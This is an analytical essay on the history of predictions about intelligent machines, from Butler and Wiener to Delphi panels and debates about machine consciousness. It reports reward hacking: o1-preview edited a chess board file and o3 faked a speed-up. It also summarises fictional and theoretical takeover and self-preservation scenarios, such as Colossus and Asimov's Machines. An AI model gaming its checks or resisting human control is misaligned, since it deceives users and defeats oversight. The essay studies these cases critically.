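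Two years later Butler argued against his own letter. *Lucubratio Ebria*, published in The Press in 1865, called it a mistake to "animalise" machines and expect them to triumph over mankind, and treated them instead as extra human limbs. Butler described an umbrella as an organ for keeping off the rain and a train as a foot that five hundred people can own at once. If machines are limbs, they cannot rebel, and the question becomes who has the most of them. The rich can buy more than the poor, so Butler, half joking, ranked the Rothschild banking family as the most astonishing organisms the world had yet seen.

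Butler used both ideas in his novel *Erewhon*, where a quarrel over machines leads to civil war. He gave the limb theory to a writer whose one serious fear is that machines will make people's powers so equal that the weak will escape the pressure of competition and pass on their weakness, until the human body is a mere vestige. In 1865, Butler had used the same analogy to suggest that machines would increase inequality. The analogy describes what a machine is to its owner but not who can afford one, and Butler made a different assumption about that in each text.

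### Moravec's children

Hans Moravec also wrote about successors, but he described them as family. In the extracts from *Mind Children* (1988) on organism.earth, he expects our "artificial progeny" to take our place. He argues that genes no longer carry everything people pass on. Much of it is culture, which people keep in their heads, in libraries and in computers, and machines do more of the work of maintaining it every year. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can continue without human biology. Moravec wrote that our DNA would then be "out of a job", and he called this change a genetic takeover.

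In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for the magazine *Wired*, Platt asked Moravec why anyone should be pleased about robots replacing humans. Moravec answered that the robots would be a continuation of us, and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before it.

The comparison of robots to children holds in part. People would make the robots and teach them, and the robots would then outdo them. But children replace parents who are going to die anyway, while the robots would replace people who have human children of their own. Children are also born with human feelings that nobody had to design. Moravec thought the robots' goals would be imitations of ours because they would learn everything from us, but an engineer would have to make sure of that, which parents mostly don't have to do.

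His detailed scenario doesn't much resemble a family either. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994), robot companies support people in comfort on Earth, under laws that voters have had built into the companies' software. The companies send research divisions into space, where sunlight and raw materials are cheap. When some parent companies fail, their divisions carry on alone and redesign themselves, and the built-in laws matter less and less. A division that falls behind its neighbours will probably be eaten for its materials. Moravec told Platt that humanity would not last long once such beings wanted the Earth, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

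Moravec argued that these machines could be expected to behave decently, because members of a society of immortals who never forget a cheat benefit from being trustworthy. That gives the machines a reason to deal honestly with one another, but a much weaker reason to deal honestly with people, who would have little left to trade.

Butler and Moravec forecast the same event, but Butler, at least if his letter is read literally, wanted to smash every machine to prevent it. The facts they cite do not show which attitude is right. Calling the machines "children" encourages readers to approve of them before anyone has established what the machines will want. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did not approve, and told Platt that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

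Moravec also based a timetable for robots on evolution. He expected four generations of general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2040, with the computing power of a reptile, a mammal, a primate and finally a human. He thought building robots up in this way would bring the fastest progress on the hardest problems, because computers already played grandmaster chess while no robot could see and grasp the pieces as well as an average person. Evolution had spent hundreds of millions of years on seeing and moving, and perhaps less than a hundred thousand on abstract reasoning. This explains well why robots are hard to build, but it does not show that engineers must take evolution's route. Good's lizard analogy had the same problem. The programs that now prove theorems and write software were not developed from robots with reptile-like abilities.

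### Wiener's slave and his genie

Norbert Wiener's 1960 article is mostly about machines that people still own and give orders to. One of his analogies is slavery, which he considered self-contradictory as well as cruel. Masters want a slave to be intelligent, so that he can help them, but also subservient. Wiener thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and that a clever Greek slave in ancient Rome must often have dominated a duller master. He inferred that as machines work at higher levels, the takeover Butler foresaw comes nearer.

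Moravec later found a difference that weakens this analogy. Enslaving a person takes force and constant vigilance because the master has to overcome the slave's inherited needs, but an engineer can build a robot to enjoy the role, just as evolution produced worker ants. The engineer still has to give the robot the right desires, though, and Moravec expected robot companies to find "creative interpretations" of their built-in laws until someone had tuned them.

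Wiener's other analogy is about that difficulty. He observed that magic in the old tales is literal-minded. The sorcerer's apprentice orders a broom to carry water, and it keeps carrying water until he nearly drowns. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. Wiener's industrial version is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier.

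He applied the same reasoning to nuclear war. A learning machine needs experience, but nobody could give it enough experience of real nuclear wars without wiping out humanity, so its programmers would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins the game but destroys the nation.

Wiener argued that disaster follows when people state their purpose incompletely to a machine that does not share their background, and the machine acts too quickly or irrevocably for them to correct it in time. Either condition alone is usually tolerable. The owner of a slow bottle factory can notice the bottles piling up and change the order, and a fast machine with the right purpose does what people want.

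A fast machine is hard to control partly because its operator lacks information. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has healthy muscles but falls over because he cannot sense his body's position. The owner of the bottle factory has a working off switch but does not know it is time to use it, so Turing's suggestion of turning off the power at strategic moments is less reassuring than it sounds. The operator can lose control this way even if the machine is no cleverer than he is.

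One weakness of the genie analogy is that a wish in a folk tale is final, while an engineer can test a program, watch it fail and rewrite the instruction. Wiener's condition about speed partly answers this objection, since he was concerned with cases where the first run does the damage. But it doesn't show that such cases are common, and in 1960 he had no example from industry.

### Samuel's refutation

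Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the checkers program that Wiener had used as his main evidence, replied in *Science* in September 1960, four months after Wiener's article. According to the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer has specified. Samuel held that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

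Samuel's argument is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to develop a will of their own and rise up, as Butler's might, but a poor answer to the problem of the bottle factory. The genies and talismans in Wiener's tales are dangerous because they do what the wisher asked. The harm can also come entirely from a subsidiary intention. Someone who orders as many bottles as possible has, in Samuel's sense, also ordered the factory to use up the owner's money.

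The meaning of "put in" is unclear even for Samuel's own program. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a *Fortune* article, describes how Samuel stored a model of the board in the computer and gave it two learning routines. One stored past positions and their outcomes, and the other improved how the program judged positions. The program soon beat him consistently. Samuel had put in the routines, and everything else followed from them and the games, so in one sense he had put in the winning strategy too. But he did not know what that strategy was, which is enough for Wiener's argument.

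By 1964 Samuel was making a stronger claim, that people must understand intelligence better to teach it to a machine than to copy it. It followed that people would always remain superior to machines. Unlike the slogan about what goes in, this forecast is testable, and it has failed. Engineers now make capable systems by training huge neural networks on examples and rewards, and they still cannot explain in detail how a trained network does most of what it does.

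Samuel had allowed for one apparent exception. If people ever built a machine as complex as the brain, it might act independently of them, but he put the chance of that at about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck supported him with an estimate that copying the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. But at those prices, the article's own figures of 10 billion cells and an average of 100 connections each give a total of about $10 billion. Today's networks are much closer to Samuel's exception than to his rule, though they are not copies of the brain.

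In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called artificial intelligence "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and he did not change his mind. In a commentary that he sent to one of Wiener's editors, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that events had shown Wiener's fears to be largely unjustified. Twenty years of mostly useful computers supported Samuel's view, but few of those computers met both of Wiener's conditions, so their good record did little to test the forecast. In the same commentary, Samuel endorsed Wiener's view from 1952 that the danger of machines lies in giving material form to our own stupidities, which is close to the moral of the bottle factory.

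### What recent systems do with their instructions

Researchers can now run Wiener's experiment on purpose. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told AI models to win against a powerful chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, tried to edit the file that recorded the pieces' positions so that the engine would be losing. In one run, the model wrote in its reasoning that its task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly. Nobody had told it to edit the file. The instructions didn't forbid it either, because a human player would have taken that rule for granted.

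A second experiment fits Wiener's theory less well. Von Arx, Chan and Barnes (2025), in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, tested models for METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do. When they asked o3, a later OpenAI model, to make a program run faster, it tampered with the timing so that the program only looked faster. They then asked it ten times whether this was what the user had intended, and each time it answered no. Wiener's genie fails because it does not grasp what the wisher means, but o3 could say, when asked, that it had not done what the user intended.

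The most likely explanation is that such a system gets its purpose from two sources, the instruction the user types and the score developers used to reward the model during training. That score can be what Wiener called "a colorful imitation" of the purpose the developers had in mind. A model rewarded for passing tests may have learned to get tests to pass, and a more careful instruction won't necessarily undo that. Wiener's checkers example is consistent with this, because the program learned from its wins and losses rather than from being told how to play.

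Some kinds of system also cheat more readily than others. In the chess study, reasoning models such as o1-preview, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, often tried to hack the game unprompted. GPT-4o and similar models tried it only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. Samuel could have taken some comfort from this difference, since it suggests that what developers put into a system affects what comes out. But the models that cheated unprompted were the ones developers had trained to solve harder problems.

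The evidence supports Wiener's claim that a machine can satisfy its instructions and still defeat their purpose. His forecast of disaster also requires that people be unable to correct the machine before it does lasting harm, and that condition was absent from these experiments. The researchers could read the records afterwards, and a false win at chess harmed nobody. The danger rises as people let such systems work longer without supervision on tasks whose results are hard to undo.

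### Stories that ran ahead of the theory

Wiener ended his article by urging scientists to use "the full strength of our imagination" to examine where their new powers might lead. Fiction writers were already doing so. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey of stories about computers, values the stories less for predicting machines than for exploring the social and moral side of new technology. A few writers went further and worked out how things could go wrong.

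In Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots follow a Prime Directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". Almost anything people enjoy can hurt them, so the robots take over almost everything. *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists the story as an early treatment of how hard it is to put human values into a machine's goals, and mentions that the robots lobotomise people who resist. Bostrom later used the term "perverse instantiation" for this kind of failure, in which a machine achieves its goal in a way its makers would hate.

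Williamson added a point that Wiener's article lacks, which is that a safeguard against misuse can also prevent repair. The inventor of the robots distrusted people, so he made the directive impossible for anyone to change, including himself. When he sees his mistake, he cannot correct it, even though the people in the story have plenty of time.

Isaac Asimov's *The Evitable Conflict* (1950) is about machines with a good goal. Four great computers, the Machines, run the world's economy under a rule against harming people. Small things start to go wrong, such as a canal falling behind schedule and a steelworks producing too much. The world's leader suspects that opponents of the Machines are ignoring their instructions. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes instead that the Machines know who disobeys them, allow for it in their calculations, and arrange the small failures so that their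 opponents lose their jobs. They reason that humanity would suffer without them, so protecting themselves is part of protecting humanity.

Twenty years later Good described a machine that picks its own operators so that nobody will switch it off, and theorists now argue that a machine with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself. Asimov had already worked this out for a benevolent machine. Moravec wanted to build an elaborate version of Asimov's laws into the robot companies he imagined as a safety measure, but in Asimov's story the laws work as designed and people still lose control of their future. Calvin thinks this is probably for the best, though a reader may disagree with her without believing that the machines are faulty.

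D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) begins with the United States giving a computer control of its nuclear weapons. Its designers have sealed it off to prevent enemy sabotage, which also prevents its own side from stopping it. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, and the two ask to be connected. When the governments cut the link, the machines use nuclear missiles to force them to restore it, and together they rule the world. Good had imagined much the same meeting in 1962, but he expected the United Nations to end up in charge.

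C. M. Cade made the argument without characters in the same year. In the passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, he expects political leaders to realise slowly that they can have superhuman machines if they make a major national effort. A government that pays for such a machine will want to use it for major decisions. If it limits the data the machine receives, the advice gets worse, and if it doesn't, it has in effect handed over the country. But a nation under such an intelligence would quickly dominate the world, and Cade thought this "sufficient to guarantee" that somebody would build one. Other nations would have to surrender control to machines of their own or submit to nations that had, and eventually a single authority would rule the whole Earth.

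Because Cade wrote an argument, a critic can look for its weak points. The weakest is the word "guarantee". Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons have not, partly because of treaties and allies, although such weapons also offer power. Cade's last step, from several governing machines to one, needs an explanation of why no two of them could hold each other off. Jones had to supply one because a novelist must say what happens next, and in his story the machines join forces. Neither writer could test his account of this step. Vinge's objection that people cannot model a mind beyond their own applies especially to a novelist's superintelligent characters.

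### Why detail convinces

A good story is persuasive partly because it is specific, but each added detail makes it less likely to come true. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that even professional forecasters can judge a more detailed scenario to be more likely. They questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them analysts working for companies, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group gave higher estimates for a scenario in which Russia also invaded Poland that year.

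The second event cannot be more probable than the first, because relations are suspended whenever both things happen. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean, which keeps a few high answers from dominating) was 0.14 per cent for the suspension and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. In a similar pair of questions about American oil consumption, the average estimates were 0.22 per cent for a 30 per cent fall and 0.36 per cent for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

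Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so none gave contradictory answers. The mistake, which Tversky and Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy, appears only when the groups are compared. Readers also see forecasts one story at a time. People have trouble imagining why two governments would break off relations, and an invasion gives them a reason. They judge how coherent the story is and report that as its probability.

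Novelists supply reasons for the events in their plots. *Colossus* needs an American machine, a Soviet machine at nearly the same moment, a connection between them and a successful nuclear threat. If each of these four steps had an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole plot would have a chance of about 41 per cent, and 80 per cent is generous. Cade's argument also depends on several steps, so the same arithmetic applies, but it needs neither the missiles nor the conversation between the computers. A reader who finds the novel more believable than Cade's argument has probably made the Istanbul mistake of judging a story more likely because it is more detailed.

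The fallacy does not affect every use of a story. If someone claims that robots will be safe as long as their makers order them to protect people from harm, Williamson's *With Folded Hands* can serve as a counterexample. A counterexample only has to be coherent, so the story can show that the order is not enough by itself even if nobody ever builds robots like his. But a forecast that the future will look like the story becomes less probable with each detail Williamson added for the story's sake.

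## Asking panels of experts

A deduction or a story reflects its author's blind spots. In the 1960s some professional forecasters tried to cancel these out by questioning many experts. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the best-known way of doing this, the Delphi method. The organisers question the experts several times, keep their answers anonymous, and show everyone a summary of them between rounds.

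RAND's researchers distrusted committees because people in a meeting tend to follow the majority or stick to an opinion they have already stated in public. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) instead used four questionnaires, sent about two months apart. About 150 people were approached for six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Eighty-two replied at least once, including the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, but more than half were engineers, physical scientists and mathematicians.

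### Four rounds of questionnaires

In the first questionnaire, panellists suggested developments that might come within the next 50 years. Gordon and Helmer pared the replies down to a list, which had 49 items for the science panel.

In the second round, each panellist spread 100 percentage points over a row of time intervals to show when an item seemed likely to happen. From these points, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each panellist gave the item an even chance of having happened. They then found the median and quartiles of these years. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975, and the middle half of the years fell between 1972 and 1988.

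In the third questionnaire, Gordon and Helmer listed the items on which the panel roughly agreed and invited objections. They asked again about the more important disputed items, sometimes in new words. This time they wanted two dates, one by which the event had even odds of happening and one by which the panelist was 90 per cent confident it would have happened. Anyone whose even-odds date was unusually early or late had to give a reason. In the fourth questionnaire, they showed the majority's opinion next to the minority's reasons and asked for dates once more.

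### From "most significant intelligence" to an IQ test

The automation panel's second questionnaire included the item "Computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth". The median answer was about 2030, but at least a quarter of the panel answered "never".

Gordon and Helmer suspected that people were reading the item in different ways. In the third round they replaced it with one about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median forecast fell to 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. For the last round they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. They also told the panel that a minority expected the machine within 20 years, because researchers would have solved general pattern recognition by then. The final median was 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and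 2000.

These figures are hard to interpret, although Gordon and Helmer wrote that they "speak for themselves". The median moved forward by some 40 years, but the question, the information the panel had, and the panel itself all changed at the same time. The automation panel returned 10 questionnaires in each of the first two rounds, 15 in the third and 19 in the fourth. Only 15 per cent of its members answered all four rounds, and 42 per cent answered just one. The new wording probably accounts for most of the shift, since a machine could score 150 on an IQ test without being the most significant intelligence on earth.

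The rewording made the forecast checkable, because anyone can give a machine an IQ test, but it replaced a question about a change in humanity's position with one about a test result. Nobody asked the panel what would follow if a machine passed. The science panel also had the original item on its list. Gordon and Helmer recorded that panel's consensus that the change would not happen for decades, if ever, and left the item out of the published forecasts.

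### What the automation panel expected

The published list has 25 developments in automation. These five show how the spread grows with distance:

| Development | Median year | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control that tracks all aircraft | 1974 | 1970–1977 |
| Widespread automatic decision-making in management and national planning | 1979 | 1977–1997 |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 |
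| A direct link between brain and computer that extends human intelligence | 2010 | 1985–2600 |
| International agreements that use the wealth from automation to guarantee everyone an economic minimum | 2024 | 2018–2100 |

Automation of enough office and service work to displace a quarter of the workforce came between the first two. Robots that would collect refuse, inspect sewers and serve as "household slaves" came between the second and third.

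Across all the panels, the middle half of the answers spanned about as many years as remained until the median date. By that rule, the quartiles for the IQ machine, which was 26 years away, should have been about 1981 and 2007. The panel's actual range was narrower, so its members agreed more than usual, even though nobody knew how to build such a machine.

The panel did consider social consequences, many of which its members had raised. Its second questionnaire listed laws against automation, centralised wiretapping, and a social explosion caused by unemployment. Almost all the members thought unemployment would be a very serious problem. A third expected social upheaval, while the majority thought governments could prevent it with suitable measures.

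Panel members proposed ten such measures and rated each for effectiveness, desirability and likelihood of adoption. The three ratings were closely related. Creating new types of job ranked near the top on all three, and laws to protect household and service jobs from automation ranked last on all three. The ratings probably agreed because the panellists' hopes influenced their forecasts, though it is possible that governments usually choose wise and effective measures. Gordon and Helmer did not entirely accept the panel's low rating of protective laws, and wrote in their own comments that services might have to be protected from automation.

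Panellists could add to the list in the first round, but only under the headings they had been given, and Gordon and Helmer decided what stayed on it. None of the six headings covered ethics or belief, so no panel was asked to consider whether a machine might deserve moral concern, or whether people would divide over building one. Gordon and Helmer did regret the lack of a panel on international relations.

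### Dates without links

Delphi panels of this kind estimate a date for each event separately. Most of the interesting claims about thinking machines are conditional, and a list of dates cannot express them. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, for example, is a claim about what would follow if someone built the first ultraintelligent machine.

In *Prospects of Technological Progress*, a paper for a conference in Tokyo, Helmer (1967) called the Delphi technique "a primitive precursor" of what was to come. He wanted future surveys to account for how one development could make another more or less likely by changing how technically difficult it was or how much people wanted it.

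Helmer thought it very probable that by 2000 highly intelligent machines would be working as effective collaborators of scientists and engineers. In the same paper, he predicted that scientific output would grow at least tenfold by then, with five times as many scientists, each at least twice as productive. He attributed the doubled productivity to better instruments and more powerful computers. If the machines were as intelligent as he expected, and their owners could copy them, the number of human scientists would hardly matter. Helmer's tenfold figure was a minimum, but he forecast the machines and the growth of science in separate parts of the paper and did not work out how the machines would affect that growth.

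"Very probable" also overstated the panel's answers. On average, the year by which panellists were 90 per cent confident that a development would occur was 1.8 times as far away as the year by which they gave it even odds. At that ratio, a development with an even chance by 1990 would reach 90 per cent confidence only by about 2011. Gordon and Helmer had already left the odds out of their summary of the world of 2000, in which automation "will have advanced" to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines".

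### Asking the people who build it

The RAND panels drew members from many fields, and probably few of them worked on machine intelligence in 1963. A decade later, two groups of researchers questioned specialists in the field.

Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, of the Lockheed Research Laboratory and the Stanford Research Institute in California, ran a Delphi study of AI experts for *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973). They first divided artificial intelligence into areas and imagined products that progress in each might lead to. They then asked the experts when each product would exist as a prototype and when it would be sold commercially. They also asked whether the products' applications and effects on society were possible, and whether they were desirable.

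Asking for two dates removes one of the ambiguities in the RAND study, where a panellist might take the arrival of a teaching machine to mean either the first one in a laboratory or one in every school. Separating what is possible from what is desirable also makes it easier to notice when experts confuse the two.

The organisers had thought up the list of products, which drew the experts' attention to the effects of those products. An expert could easily judge what an automatic medical adviser would do to doctors, but neither an intelligence explosion nor a general change in beliefs about minds would come from any one product. Firschein and colleagues also started from the view that machines were still far from anything as complex as human thought, which made such questions seem less urgent.

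Donald Michie, of the Department of Machine Intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, asked computer scientists directly about takeover. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), published in *Nature*, reports his 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. He also asked how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human, when there would be significant industrial benefits, and when the field and the study of the brain would begin to help each other.

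The answers about human-level intelligence varied widely. In a review of old AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) reports figures from Firschein and colleagues' paper, in which 27 per cent expected it within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later than that (the total exceeds 100 because of rounding). A majority therefore expected it by 2022. Muehlhauser notes that Michie does not seem to have asked how confident the respondents were, so confident and tentative answers count equally.

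About half of those who answered the question about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs called it "negligible". Most of the rest called it "substantial" and a few "overwhelming", at a time when the best robots could pack simple objects or assemble a water pump. Most of the specialists also thought that success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to wither.

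The takeover answers are hard to interpret, because "substantial" could mean a 5 per cent chance or a 50 per cent one, or could describe how bad a takeover would be rather than how likely. Michie did not say whether the respondents who expected human-level machines soon were also the ones who feared a takeover. Comparing the two answers would have been the most direct test of whether they thought such machines would lead to one. The poll was not a Delphi study, so respondents neither had to give reasons nor saw each other's.

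In the same article, Michie described a working party that met for five days at Lake Como in June 1972 and raised a danger that the poll had left out. Its members expected computer networks to run a city's telephones, electricity, police, banks and hospitals, and later to plan and make decisions. City dwellers might then come to depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. The group suggested procedures for auditing programs and research into programs that could explain other programs. No machine would have to intend this kind of takeover, which is close to the dependence Samuel Butler had described in 1863. Someone who called the risk of takeover "negligible" in the poll could still have thought such dependence likely. The working party could raise this danger because its members were free to choose what to discuss.

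### Agreement and its price

Panels have a clear advantage over a single author because they show how much informed people disagree. Muehlhauser records that Good's date for the decisive machine was 1978 when he wrote in 1962 and about 1994 when he wrote in 1970. Someone who read only one of Good's papers would not have known how much his estimate could change. Gordon and Helmer show that experts' dates for the brain link ranged from the 1980s to dates too distant to be useful. Asking panelists for their reasons also brings out considerations that one writer might overlook.

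In exchange, the reader gets less argument. Unlike Good's reasoning, a median of 1990 has no premises that a critic can attack, because each panellist may have reached a date by a different route. Gordon and Helmer knew this, and hoped that collecting the panellists' reasons might eventually lead to a proper theory.

The later rounds of a Delphi study also narrow the disagreement that makes panels informative. On questions that Gordon and Helmer repeated, the final range between the quartiles was typically about five eighths as wide as the first. Some of that came from clearer wording and some, presumably, from learning. But the procedure also encouraged agreement, because only panellists outside the main range had to defend their dates in writing. A busy panellist could avoid that work by moving an estimate a few years towards the middle. Gordon and Helmer admitted that the method applied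 mild social pressure, and that they should have pressed the minority harder for its reasons and let the others criticise those reasons, even if that required another round.

People can argue openly with an authority more readily than RAND's researchers feared. Muehlhauser quotes a 1961 discussion in which John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, told John Pierce of Bell Labs that Pierce's general picture of computers was almost completely false. Pierce, who had said he was no expert on computers, replied that he was "not at all converted" and answered McCarthy point by point. This one exchange does not show that committees work well, but it gave the audience far more to judge by than a line or two of anonymous reasons would have.

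The choice of experts matters as well. Of the 82 people in the RAND study, 42 were RAND staff or consultants, who shared an employer and probably many assumptions. Volunteers from other panels also added their answers, and one respondent objected to diluting an expert's opinion with the guesses of people who knew less. Michie's respondents knew the subject much better, but they had chosen to spend their careers on it and had an interest in its importance. They would therefore tend to predict earlier dates, and might play down the dangers. No way of choosing a panel avoids both problems, though an organiser can question different groups and compare their answers.

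Gordon and Helmer conceded that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous. Their list includes "Education becoming a respectable leisure pastime", which nobody could assign to a particular year. One respondent pointed out that two people who agreed completely about technology and politics might still give dates at opposite ends of the range because they had read the question differently. Some of the spread in the published figures therefore comes from different readings of the questions rather than uncertainty about the future.

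Clearer wording helps, but a question about a well-defined event can still mislead. Suppose organisers asked for the year in which AI will outperform leading professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Unlike "the most significant intelligence on earth", this wording specifies a standard and whose work to compare. But the event would not happen until AI surpassed the professionals in the last of these occupations, so a late median would be compatible with enormous changes to office work long before it.

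A panel's median also depends on whether "never" counts as an answer. Gordon and Helmer counted it, so it became the upper quartile for their original item. Suppose that 40 people on a panel of 100 answer "never", and that the median date among the other 60 is 2050. Only about 30 people then expect the event by 2050, and the median of all 100 answers could be decades later. If the organisers publish only the 60 dates, readers will think the panel was more confident than it was.

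## Using philosophical questions to make predictions

RAND's panels had no heading for ethics or belief, but Nick Bostrom thought philosophical questions, such as whether a machine can have a mind, could be used to make forecasts. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), he proposed a new type of philosophy "whose aim is prediction".

Bostrom wanted polymaths for this work, people who would learn enough of several sciences to see how a finding in one affects another. He accepted that nobody can master every science and that specialists would still make the discoveries. But no single science covers the question of whether humanity will survive its own technology, so specialists leave it to politicians and the popular press. Bostrom thought philosophers suited the job because new subjects had often developed within philosophy before becoming separate fields, and because philosophical training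 teaches people to make vague ideas precise. His more surprising claim was that some old philosophical problems bear on what will happen.

One of his examples was the doomsday argument, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived and the philosopher John Leslie developed. Imagine an urn that is equally likely to hold ten numbered balls or a million. You draw a ball at random and it is number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is 1 in 10 if the urn holds ten and 1 in a million if it holds a million, so the odds are now 100,000 to 1 that it holds ten.

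The same reasoning can be applied to people instead of balls, numbered in order of birth. Your number is about 60 billion. That number is a thousand times as likely if 100 billion people will ever live as it is if 100 trillion will. Someone who considered only these two possibilities, and gave the first a 1 per cent chance, should then raise it to about 91 per cent.

The doomsday argument's forecast depends on whether you may treat your own place in history as a random draw, which is a question in the philosophy of probability, and not on evidence about weapons, disease or machines. Bostrom once thought he could explain what was wrong with the argument, but by 1997 he was no longer sure. The forecast also depends on whom you count. He suggested that superhuman computers might count among humanity's descendants, in which case a short future for humans alone could mean that machines had replaced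 them.

### Beliefs about machine minds

Bostrom argued that two classic puzzles would have practical effects once the technology existed. One is whether a computer can be conscious. The other is whether a person survives "destructive uploading", in which someone scans their brain, destroys it, and simulates it on a computer.

If each puzzle has a correct answer that people can reach by thinking hard enough, informed opinion will tend to settle on that answer. Opinion affects what people accept. If they think computers can never be conscious, they will be less willing to let superintelligent machines gradually replace humanity, and if they think uploading kills the person, they will refuse it. So a philosopher who works out the right answer now has learned something about what people will choose later.

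People's opinions about minds are a less reliable guide to their choices than they seem, because people often act against those opinions. Many people who eat pork believe that pigs can suffer. A government that expected machines to make it richer or safer might build them regardless of what its philosophers had concluded. But the forecast does not have to assume that opinion will settle on the truth. If beliefs affect choices, a forecaster can ask people what they believe.

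Hilary Putnam, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already denied that there was a correct answer. In *Robots*, Putnam (1964) imagined a robot called Oscar that is "psychologically isomorphic" to a human being. This means that the best psychological theory of Oscar uses the same states and laws as the best theory of people, although Oscar has electronic switches instead of neurons.

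Putnam thought the usual arguments for and against Oscar being conscious were bad. One argument against it is that a robot's joke is really its programmer's, just as a gramophone record only plays back someone else's music. Putnam replied that a robot could start out as helpless as a baby, grow up among people and one day invent a joke its programmer had never thought of. Another argument is that a robot cannot be conscious because its makers designed its behaviour. But by the same reasoning, if we discovered that superintelligent creators had designed our behaviour, we would have to conclude that we are not conscious either. Putnam also rejected the materialists' claim that consciousness is just a property of suitably organised matter, because it left open whether Oscar's kind of organisation was suitable.

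In his own argument, Putnam supposed that robots like Oscar build machines of their own, which he called ROBOTS, and that a robot philosopher wonders whether ROBOTS have sensations. The robot knows everything about how a ROBOT works, physically and psychologically. Putnam thought we would see no reason to believe that any further fact was hidden from the robot. He held that we are in the same position towards robots as they are towards ROBOTS, so whether Oscar is conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". The decision is whether to treat robots as members of our community of speakers. Putnam preferred to include them, because he thought discriminating between soft and hard bodies was as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

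Readers can reject the analogy if they think feeling pain really differs from behaving as if one felt it. On that view, the robot philosopher doesn't know whether it hurts to be a damaged ROBOT, and we don't know whether it hurts to be Oscar when he is damaged. Rogers Albritton, who replied to the paper at the same symposium, thought Putnam "too ready to give robots the vote", though he did not doubt that people faced with an actual talking robot might helplessly accept it.

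If Putnam was right, there is no answer for informed opinion to settle on, so the forecast has to be about politics, as his own was. He called his subject the "civil rights of robots" because it might become a civil rights issue much faster than anyone then expected. He thought that once robots existed and argued that they were alive, philosophical prejudices against them would all too probably develop into "conservative political attitudes". He wanted philosophers to discuss the matter while nobody yet had a stake in it.

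In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky later turned Putnam's comparison with skin colour into a principle. If two beings have the same functions and the same conscious experience, and differ only in what they are made of, they have the same moral status. This principle is easier to accept than Putnam's conclusion because it assumes we already know who is conscious. It does not settle Oscar's case, where the dispute is whether he has any experience at all.

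Good gave a value of zero to a "zombie world" of unconscious machines, which shows how much might depend on whether machines are conscious. In Big Think's *Automation Nightmare*, David Chalmers calls a similar world, full of superhuman machines without consciousness, a "massive failure mode". The two judgements are compatible because Good and Chalmers were comparing the zombie world with different alternatives. Good had in mind societies in which most people live in misery, which would be worse than a world with no value. Chalmers had in mind a future that might have been full of experience, which would be better.

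This complicates Bostrom's forecast. Two voters might agree that machines can never be conscious and still disagree about replacement, if one thinks human life is mostly good and the other thinks it is mostly suffering. To predict their votes, the forecaster has to ask them about both machine consciousness and the value of human life.

### The opinions people now hold

In a 2024 survey published in 2025, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public when AI systems with subjective experience would exist. The median researcher gave a 25 per cent chance by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100, and the median member of the public gave 30 and 60 per cent. Few people in either group, then, thought machine consciousness impossible. But both groups supported protecting the welfare of such systems much less than protecting animals or the environment, and both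 were divided over whether anyone should create them. This is some evidence that believing machines could be conscious does not settle what people want done about them, although answers about a hypothetical machine may be a poor guide to what people would do about a real one.

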